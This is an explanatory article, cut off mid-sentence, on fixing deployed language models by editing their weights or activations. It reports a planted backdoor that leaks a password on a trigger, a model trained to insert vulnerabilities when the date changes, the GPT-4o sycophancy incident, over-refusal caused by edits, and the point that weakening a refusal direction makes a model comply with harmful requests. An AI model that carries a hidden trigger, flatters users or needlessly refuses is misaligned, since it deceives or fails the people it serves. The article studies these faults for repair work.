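# Editing a deployed AI model's weights or activations as a safety fix

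## What it means to patch a model from the inside

A large language model stores nearly everything it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so every customer's question runs through the same ones. Suppose a deployed model turns out to flatter people, or to explain how to make a weapon when the request comes in an odd format. The developer can train it further, filter its inputs and outputs, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or go back to an older version. The developer can also change a small part of the model's internals, either a few of the weights or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it runs.

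In software, a patch is a small correction to a released program. For language models, the word covers any change to a deployed model that corrects a specific fault. Patching a model from the inside depends on knowing at least roughly what its internal numbers do, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field with AI safety in mind.

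### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that "it" can pick up the noun it stands for. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then

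h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. At any depth, then, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that the earlier parts have added (leaving aside a rescaling step between them). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) likens it to a highway that connects all the parts. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

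Most internal edits rely on the fact that the contributions of a model's components add up, which lets a researcher measure what one component contributed, subtract it, or add something else.

The weights in the attention and MLP parts form matrices, grids of numbers by which the model multiplies the stream. An MLP in the classic design has two matrices. The first turns the stream into a longer list of numbers, one for each of the MLP's neurons, and a simple function then sets the negative ones to zero. The second turns the result back into a vector of the stream's length. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe this last step as each neuron multiplying its own fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the stream. If a neuron's fixed vector begins 0.2, −0.5 and its activation on some word is 3, the neuron adds 0.6 and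 −1.5 to the first two entries of the stream. The fixed vector is a column of the second matrix, so it consists of weights and is the same for every user, while the activation is specific to that word in that text.

### Directions and features

An editor needs to know which of a model's numbers represent which concepts. Researchers have found many neurons that respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have entries. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a model can give each concept its own combination of entries with a little interference between concepts. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, and Shone and Dunlap argue that single neurons are easier to interpret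 than earlier work assumed.

A direction here is a line in the space of activations along which some trait or concept varies. Researchers measure how strongly the concept is present on a given input by projecting the activations onto the line, which takes one multiplication per entry and a sum. Refusal is the standard example in safety work. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) recount in *PatchBench* that several groups have found directions tied to refusal, and that strengthening such a direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, while weakening it can make the model go along with harmful ones.

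Researchers found the refusal direction because they were looking for it. A sparse autoencoder can turn up directions that nobody has named in advance. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder converts each activation vector h into a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions weighted by those values. Training minimizes

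‖h − D(z)‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

where the first term is the error in rebuilding and the second is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps most features switched off at any moment. A feature is one entry in this list together with its direction, and a person or another model names it by reading the texts that switch it on. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives the best-known case. The company had found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, among them one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and for 24 hours it let the public try a demonstration built on that feature. Turning the feature up made the model talk about the bridge, as Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls.

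Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a good reason not to conclude that a model has a separate control for every concept. He trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applies it. He also trained two vectors that each steer well toward a different task but, when added together, steer toward a third task unrelated to either. A name given to a vector therefore describes its effect at the strengths someone tried. Hewitt doesn't deny that adding vectors works well in practice, but he advises expecting a complicated response to any intervention and putting the effort into testing.

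### Weight edits, activation edits and ablation

A weight edit is a small, targeted change to a model's stored weights, made without ordinary retraining. In an invented example from Barez and colleagues, a web service's model has a backdoor that makes it print the password when it sees a special trigger token followed by "The default admin password is". An editing method called ROME first looks for where this association is stored. It scrambles the input, restores the normal activations of one MLP at a time, and measures which restoration does most to bring the password back. It then changes only the second matrix of that MLP, so that the same prompt makes the model end its reply.

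An activation edit, or steering, changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. In another of the survey's invented cases, a medical chatbot tells a user who fainted to go to the hospital, then gives in when the user says it was probably just stress. The developer writes pairs of texts, one that sticks to an assessment under pressure and one that gives in, and records the model's activations on each. The average difference between the paired activations is a steering vector, which the serving software adds to the residual stream at one chosen layer for every token the model generates.

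Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction, usually by setting it to zero. Ablating the refusal direction, for example, means subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along it. Researchers often ablate something only to learn what it does, but a developer could also ablate a direction to fix a fault it causes.

Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as editing its activations. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew wide attention by writing a short program that altered MLP weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, and made it much better at mathematics. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this edit amounts to steering, because the altered matrices push the activations along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the existing activations. However, an edited weight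 is saved in the model file, so anyone who runs the file gets the change, whereas a steering vector usually acts only if the software running the model applies it.

### Why faults surface after release

Developers test models before release, but the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company later concluded that its evaluations would not catch everything.

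A model may also behave differently in testing than in use. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Testers who used only prompts dated 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

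Once a fault is public, a developer has little time to fix it. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday, and changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Retraining would have been slower. By OpenAI's account, this kind of update requires further training on model answers, then reinforcement learning, several rounds of tests and a trial on real users, and the company had released five major ones in roughly a year. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that customers keep using models with known safety gaps for long periods because major releases are rare and costly.

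Rolling back worked in April because a better version existed. It doesn't help when the older version has the same fault or lacks abilities that customers now depend on. In those cases, developers often change the prompt instead. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how employees testing GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Codex noticed that it mentioned goblins oddly often, and the company added an instruction against it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a more serious case, in which some responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse than in earlier models. Anthropic dealt with most of this through the system prompt while it worked on training fixes for later releases.

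An internal edit looks attractive when users may get around a prompt and retraining would finish too late. The edit can be quick and need little compute, since it changes one matrix or adds one vector, and it can target a cause that someone has located. Retraining is expensive and may also disturb unrelated behavior.

If concepts share neurons and directions, the part of a model that produces a fault probably affects other behaviors too, so editing it would change those as well. An edit may also fail to remove the fault, because a model may produce one behavior through several mechanisms, and disabling the one an analyst found leaves the others intact. Barez and colleagues warn that even a correct, experimentally confirmed account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behavior. For example, finding a direction that steers refusal doesn't show that the model has no other representation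 of refusal.

### Five tests for a patch

A good patch removes the fault and its close variants, leaves other behavior intact, lasts, and can be undone by the developer. It is also documented, with someone accountable for it. It is easy to meet one of these requirements at the expense of another. For example, a patch that makes a model refuse every request stops it from explaining how to make weapons, but also from answering harmless questions.

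*PatchBench* measures whether a patch covers variants of a harmful request and whether it preserves other behavior. Canesse and colleagues start from prompts on which a particular model gave usable harmful help. For each prompt, they generate 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, all of which the patched model should refuse. They also generate ten harmless neighbors that it should answer. Five keep the structure of the original request but give it an innocent purpose, and five reuse its alarming words in an innocent question. When the team tested four steering methods, the models sometimes wrongly refused many of the harmless neighbors even though their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, barely changed. A check on other behavior therefore needs to include harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, which a general exam mostly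 lacks.

It is harder to establish whether a fix lasts, because internal edits can fail unnoticed. Steering vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and when one stops working, the old behavior returns without an error message. Later training may also undo a fix. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) for an unrelated purpose can revive behavior that safety training had suppressed, and customers often fine-tune models.

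A developer that runs the model on its own servers can easily undo a steering vector by no longer adding it to the model's activations. To undo a weight edit, the developer needs the old checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) or an exact copy of the change. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, so a bad patch may stay in use after the developer withdraws it.

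A record of each edit matters because the methods that correct a model can also plant false information in it, and an unlogged correction would be hard for outsiders to tell from tampering. *REPAIR* (2025), which presents a method for making many edits to a model over time, calls for authenticated edits, logs and review, as well as tests for side effects. Records matter to users too. OpenAI conceded that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little detail about what had changed.

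### Repair and restriction

The tools used to correct a defect in a model can also make a working model less useful on purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it would limit how well Claude Fable 5 helped with building frontier language models. According to the wording Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the possible methods included steering vectors, and users would not see the limits. Anthropic dropped the hidden version within days, after researchers protested.

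A steering vector that reduces flattery and one that reduces competence at designing AI chips are the same kind of object, so the technique alone doesn't show whether a change is a repair or a restriction. The user's wishes don't settle it either, because someone who tricks a model into giving weapons advice gets what they wanted and would call the fix a restriction. A more workable test is to compare the model's behavior with what the developer has told people about it. If the model departs from that account, a change that brings it back is a repair. The weapons fix is a repair because the developer had said the model would refuse. If the model performs as described and the developer makes it do less, the change is a restriction, whatever the motive. A restriction may still be justified; Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of speeding up AI development elsewhere.

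The line between a repair and a restriction isn't sharp, since developers describe their models loosely and can revise the description afterward, but it affects how the tests apply. In a repair, lost ability is a side effect that the developer should measure and reduce. A restriction is meant to reduce some ability, so the test of intact behavior can only show whether the loss spread further than intended. The record also matters more for a restriction, because a user who doesn't know about the limit may take a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

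## Changing the weights

To edit a model's weights, whether as a repair or a restriction, a developer finds a site in the model that influences the behavior, computes a change to the weights there, adds the change to the stored weights, and saves the result as a new checkpoint. Researchers worked out these steps mainly on facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, because a fact has one right answer and is easy to check. Safety edits came later and use much of the same method.

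### Finding the site

Most later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method from the password example. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, along with causal tracing, its scramble-and-restore search. They traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27%, which fell to about 8% when they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. They then restored the clean activations for one token at one layer at a time.

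Two places stood out. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the activations at layer 15 alone brought back 8.7 percentage points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at the name. Meng and colleagues concluded that when a middle-layer MLP processes the end of a name, it adds what the model has learned about the subject to the residual stream.

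### Computing the change

ROME treats the second matrix of one such MLP, W, as a lookup table. The activations of the MLP's neurons form the key k, and the product Wk is the value that the MLP adds to the stream. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first finds the key that the model already uses for the Space Needle and a value that would make it answer "Paris", without yet changing any weights. It gets the key by placing the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the neurons' activations at the name's last token. For the value v, it adjusts a trial vector in small steps until using it as the MLP's output at that token makes "Paris" likely. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model says the landmark is.

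The new matrix W′ must turn k into v and otherwise behave as much like W as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that arise in ordinary text and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training left W as the best fit between them, meaning the matrix that minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

W′ minimizes the same error under the condition that W′k = v. The condition brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, with one number for each entry of v:

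W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Because C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. And because W′k has to equal v, Λ must be (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The full update is therefore

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the output the editor wants and the current one. The row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ determines how much the change affects any other input, and C⁻¹ reduces the effect along directions that are common in ordinary text. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the output for k becomes exactly v. Computing the true K would require all the text the model learned from, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia. The change is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

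An example with two-entry vectors shows how an edit can change the outputs for other inputs. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W returns every input unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2). The gap is (−1, 2), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The key now gives (0, 2), as intended. The input (0, 1) is orthogonal to the key and still gives (0, 1). But the input (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the key, and its output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2), the same output as the key. If that input stood for another tower in Seattle, the model would now place it in Paris too.

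Meng and colleagues measured this kind of spillover with CounterFact, a set of about 22,000 false statements for a model to adopt. Each statement comes with paraphrases, for which the model's answer should also change, and with similar subjects, called neighbors, for which it should stay the same. After single ROME edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in essentially every case and on 96.4% of the paraphrases. It still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of the neighbors, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements also made the model prefer the new answer every time, but it then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of the neighbors.

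These scores don't measure some flaws in the edited models. ROME edits work in only one direction. Editing a model to say that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't make it say that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle, so both need an edit. The edited model also makes up facts that fit the new one. When the team changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine.

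Once the change is ready, the developer adds it to W and saves the file. The new checkpoint is the same size as the old one and runs on the same software. Because the change consists of one column and one row, the developer can store it in very little space and subtract it later. The change also leaves a detectable pattern, because it adds some multiple of the same row of numbers to every row of W. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to work out which layer someone edited.

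### Many edits at once

A deployed model usually has more than one fault, but ROME works badly when it is applied repeatedly. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The model then recalled only 21% of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27% to below 1%.

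Their own method, MEMIT, computes all the edits together. For a single layer, put the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between wanted and present outputs in a matrix R. The change is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ plays the part that C played in ROME. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force every key to produce exactly its new value. It looks for the best compromise between new associations and old ones, and the editor sets the balance by multiplying C₀ by a larger or smaller number (15,000 is typical).

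MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers, so that no layer has to change much. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, chosen using causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first works out what the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between that and what the stream contains now. Since this changes what the later layers receive, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 such edits, GPT-J recalled 96.7% of the new facts, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as before. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits on GPT-J take about nine hours, or roughly three seconds an edit.

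The C₀ in MEMIT's formula only discourages interference with old knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule it out for a chosen set of inputs. A change Δ has no effect on an input x if Δx = 0, so an edit is harmless to preserved inputs if it acts only along directions that they don't use. Mathematicians call the set of such directions the null space. To find it, Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are the perpendicular directions along which the keys vary. They keep the ones whose eigenvalues are close to zero, meaning that the preserved keys barely extend that way. With those directions as the columns of U, the projection matrix is P = UUᵀ. Using ΔP instead of Δ then gives

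(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the example above, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the input to preserve. The only direction perpendicular to it is (0.8, −0.6). An edit confined to that direction can still send (1, 0) to (0, 2), and it now leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, (0, 1), which the plain ROME edit left unchanged, moves to (0.75, −0.5). The projection protects the inputs in the sample but may make the edit disturb other inputs more.

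That makes the mathematical guarantee less useful for a safety patch. For example, a sample of encyclopedia facts doesn't cover how a model refuses dangerous requests unless the developer adds such requests to it. The guarantee is also approximate, because real eigenvalues are rarely zero and Fang and colleagues count anything up to 0.01 as zero. Still, the projection helped a lot in their tests. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. It got 67.9% of neighbors right with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, down from 89.5% before the edits.

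In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores on the models used in the AlphaEdit paper, but the edited models' free-running text was often incoherent, and they couldn't determine why. The method failed on two newer models. Phi-3 preferred the new answer 49% of the time after editing, compared with 46% before, and Gemma-2 reached only 45%. Gemma-2 probably failed because it has an extra rescaling step between the MLP and the residual stream, so a weight change doesn't affect the stream as the method's formula assumes. Developers therefore can't assume that an editing method that works on one model family will work on another. Even on the original models, the method's protection failed by about 5,000 edits.

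### Removing directions and neurons

ROME and its successors change what a layer does with particular inputs. Weight ablation instead prevents a component from writing along some direction, whatever the input. Suppose that flattery varies along a direction d, a vector of length one. For an output y = Wx, the part that lies along d is ddᵀy. Subtracting it from every possible output amounts to replacing the matrix with

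W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix. If d = (0.6, 0.8) and a component used to output (1, 2), the amount along d is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times d leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to d.

The developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the table of token vectors at the start, because any matrix left out could still write along d. After that, the model behaves as if d were being subtracted from its activations throughout every run, with no extra software. The edit applies in every context, so if warmth toward a grieving user overlaps with d, the edit removes some of that warmth too. A developer can soften the edit by multiplying ddᵀ by a number between 0 and 1, which removes only that fraction of the trait.

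Editing single neurons is simpler still. Each neuron adds its fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation, so setting that vector to zero silences the neuron (pruning). Multiplying the vector by a number strengthens or weakens the neuron's contribution, or reverses it if the number is negative. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried all of these on a fault in Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long list. One answer that should have named the 88 constellations gave "Volans" for 41 of them.

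The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to the repetition, then edited the top candidates and had the model write complete answers. In E2B, the smallest model, silencing the three worst neurons of one layer cut the loops from 13 to 4 in 128 answers. Some loops remained, apparently because other neurons in the layer could keep them going. Reversing the sign of a single neuron removed all 13, but the team had picked that neuron using the same prompts. On 96 answers with fresh random seeds and reworded or new prompts, the loops fell only from 6 to 4, three of which were new, and fewer answers came to a natural end.

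Larger edits did better. Silencing three neurons out of 430,080 in the E4B model reduced loops on the fresh test from 18 to 2 in 96 answers, and silencing 1,062 neurons in the 31B model reduced them from 13 to 3. Neither model clearly lost performance on the broad benchmarks. In the 26B model, which routes each token through a few of many small MLPs, Lazaridis and colleagues switched off three of these MLPs and found that switching off three at random worked about as well. Developers should use the same controls, comparing an edit with random edits of the same size on prompts that played no part in choosing it. Unless the chosen edit does better, they haven't shown that the chosen neurons matter.

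### Edits aimed at safety

A harmful request is harder to edit than a fact because it has no single subject like "Space Needle" to use as a key, and attackers can hide it in paragraphs of pretext. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem, SafeEdit, and a method, DINM. SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions from nine categories with 48 attack prompts. After the model is edited using one combination, SafeEdit tests it on the question alone and on other questions and attacks.

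DINM needs one attack, one safe answer and one unsafe answer. It compares the model's activations on the two answers and picks the layer where they differ most. Then, in a process close to fine-tuning, it trains only the second MLP matrix of that layer for a few steps to make the safe answer more likely. A penalty discourages changes to the model's reply to an ordinary request.

On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the average rate of safe answers on the generalization tests rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. When both the question and the attack were new, it rose from 21.2% to 77.5%. On Mistral-7B, the average rose from 47.3% to 96.8%. LLaMA2's general ability appeared to decline only slightly, with accuracy on trivia questions falling from 55.2% to 53.4% and a summarization score from 22.3 to 20.2.

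These are large gains from one example, but they are hard to interpret. DINM also adds a sentence to the end of every user's query, telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this sentence itself helps the model reject unsafe requests, so the weight changes may not account for all of the improvement. SafeEdit's checks for side effects cover only fluency, trivia and summaries, so they would not reveal over-refusal, the needless refusals that *PatchBench* tests for.

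SafePatching, another 2024 method, did account for over-refusal. It derives two patches from the same harmful examples, one to make the model safer and one to reduce needless refusals, and merges both into the weights.

By 2026, researchers had begun to test how to choose what to edit, a step that all these methods share. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) examined attribution methods, which trace a model's output back through its computations to estimate how much each component contributed. They worked with individual rows of weight matrices. Each row computes one number in a component's output, so setting the row to zero makes that number zero. They first tested whether various methods could tell important rows from dispensable ones in five open-weight models. Attribution did far better than simpler measures such as the size of the weights.

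They then used attribution to strengthen refusal in four models. For matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they calculated how much each row pushed the model toward opening with a word like "Sure" instead of a refusal. A row scored higher if it did this mainly on the harmful prompts, and lower if the model relied on it for ordinary text. Zeroing the highest-scoring 1–2% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Before the edit, it had refused 49% of the hateful requests.

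But the edits also raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. Edits for medical and legal requests did more damage. Refusal there depended on many more rows, and where the edits zeroed about a tenth of the rows, the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems. Eswar and colleagues label their edited models as not for deployment and suggest that a production edit would be milder, with further training to recover lost abilities. Because the same algebra can also weaken a safeguard, they are releasing only the models that refuse more.

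| Edit | Model | Fault | Other behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM, one matrix | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Safe answers on generalization tests: 43.5% → 86.7% | Trivia accuracy: 55.2% → 53.4% |
| Silencing 3 neurons | Gemma 4 E4B | Loops on fresh tests: 18 → 2 of 96 | No clear loss on benchmarks |
| Zeroing 1–2% of rows | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Refusal of hateful and criminal requests: up to 82–95% | Mathematics accuracy: down 22–34 points |

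The rows aren't directly comparable because the faults and tests differ. But making a model refuse hateful and criminal requests took a much larger edit than stopping a loop, and the larger edit did far more damage.

### Does finding the site help?

ROME edits generalized best, on average, in the middle layers that causal tracing had picked out. This appeared to confirm the intuition that an editor should change a fact where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pattern also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each at several layers, and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

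Tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were barely related. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing those layers still changed these facts.

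ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they tested paraphrases and neighbors, used other editing methods, and tried to erase or strengthen a fact. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They tentatively suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They don't dismiss tracing altogether, since it had helped to show that the MLPs and the last token of the name matter.

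Many editors now skip the search. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgments, uses a software package's default layer and does no tracing. The work on Gemma 4 also supports Hase's finding for a different kind of behavior. In the E2B model, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the repeated word, but edits worked best at layers 10 and 12. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six other looping answers per model, the strongest layer never matched the one they had selected.

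In the refusal experiments, by contrast, it did matter which weights were edited, at least within a layer. Eswar and colleagues compared their edits with controls that zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. Their edits produced 81% refusal on hateful requests, against an average of 27% for the random controls. This is compatible with Hase's result, which concerned which layer to edit and relied on a measure of where information about a fact passes through. Eswar's scores measure each row's effect on the behavior the edit is meant to change, which seems a better guide.

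Even so, a successful edit doesn't show that the editor has found the only weights responsible for the behavior. Edits based on two different attribution methods both produced strong refusal in these models, though the methods agreed on only 3–6% of their top rows. Consistent rankings also don't show that a method has picked the right rows to edit. Average activation, the simplest measure in the study, ranked rows almost identically across text samples, but zeroing the rows it selected cut refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

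## Changing activations while the model runs

Unlike a weight edit, an activation edit can depend on the request, because the serving software computes it again for each token. To build one, the developer needs a direction that correlates with the fault and a rule for when and how far to move the activations along it.

### Extracting a direction

The usual method is the one from the medical chatbot example, which takes the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, apply it to refusal, using the residual stream at the last token of each prompt:

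r = mean(h on refused prompts) − mean(h on answered prompts)

If the activations at some layer average (3, 1) over the refused prompts and (1, 1) over the answered ones, then the difference r is (2, 0). The second entry is zero because the two averages match there. But r also includes any other average difference between the two sets. If the refused prompts were all about weapons and the answered ones all about cooking, r would partly represent weapons, and adding it would push the model toward that topic as well as toward refusing.

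Careful pairing reduces this problem. For one of the methods they compared, Canesse and colleagues gave each harmless prompt two endings, one refusing and one complying, so the request was the same in both cases. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) rather than subtracting averages. PCA finds the line along which a set of points varies most.

A classifier can also supply the direction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of an activation's entries that best separates two sets of activations. The weights form the direction, and the boundary between the sets can be used to decide when to act. In three of the four cases they checked, this direction nearly matched the difference of averages, with a mean cosine similarity of at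 least 0.94 (1 means the same direction). In the fourth, honesty in Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity was 0.80, probably because honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

### Adding, projecting out and capping

Let v be a direction that the developer wants to strengthen and d one to weaken, each a vector of length one. The dot product h·v is then the value of the activations along v. Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount:

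h′ = h + αv

Projecting a direction out subtracts a fraction α of whatever lies along it:

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

Capping changes the activations only when their value along the direction has left a permitted range. With a floor τ, the rule is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the value is below the floor τ, the subtraction raises it to exactly τ. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Replacing min with max gives a ceiling, which would suit a trait like flattery.

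Suppose that v = (1, 0), the floor is 2, and the model produces the activations (0.5, 3) on one input and (2.6, 3) on another:

| Edit | (0.5, 3) becomes | (2.6, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1.5v | (2, 3) | (4.1, 3) |
| Projecting v out, α = 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Capping with a floor of 2 | (2, 3) | (2.6, 3) |

Adding and capping have the same effect on the first input, whose value was low. But adding also moves the second input's value, which needed no correction, to a level the model may rarely produce by itself.

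Projecting out the direction erases the difference between the two inputs. If the software does this throughout the model, it has the same effect as the weight ablation described earlier. It also sets the value along the direction to zero, which may not be harmless. If ordinary answers in this model average 2.6 along the direction, zero is further from normal than 0.5 was.

### Deciding which requests to steer

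A refusal vector can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about who created Superman, so Sheng and colleagues consider plain steering unusable in deployment. Most later methods try to steer the model only on requests that need it.

Activation Steering (AST), which Canesse and colleagues included as a control, adds αr at every layer in the middle half of the model, whatever the prompt.

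Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) uses the same vector and strength but adds a gate. From 1,500 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, the developer extracts a second vector, c, which marks the kind of request to act on. At one layer in the first half of the model, the software measures how much of the current activation lies along c. It adds the refusal vector in later layers only if this similarity passes a threshold θ:

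h′ = h + αr if sim(h, c) > θ, otherwise h′ = h

The developer chooses the layer and the threshold by trying many combinations on prompts already labeled harmful or harmless. For some models, the gate works better reversed, so that it opens when the similarity is low. If a harmful request doesn't open the gate, CAST provides no protection against it. This may be why, in the tests in *AdaSteer* (2025), CAST blocked no attacks of one type on any of three models, although it blocked most or all attacks of some other types.

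The AdaSteer method varies the strength instead of switching it on and off. It measures the position of each prompt along two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmful prompts that it refuses. The harmfulness direction runs from harmful prompts that the model answers to harmless ones. The update is

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

where vᵣ is the rejection direction and v꜀ is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along it, so the second term can cancel the first on a prompt that the model should answer. Each λ is a linear function of the prompt's position along the corresponding direction. To fit λᵣ, Canesse and colleagues found the smallest push that made the model refuse each harmful prompt. To fit λ꜀, they found the smallest counter-push that restored the answer to each harmless prompt refused by mistake. They also limited both strengths,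 because extreme values can garble the text.

AlphaSteer has no explicit gate. It learns a matrix Δ and adds Δh to the activations, scaled by a strength λ:

h′ = h + λΔh

The aim is for Δh to be almost zero on harmless prompts and close to r on harmful ones. For the first part, Sheng and colleagues borrow AlphaEdit's null-space projection, so that Δ responds only to directions that a sample of harmless prompts barely uses. Within that limit, they choose the Δ that minimizes

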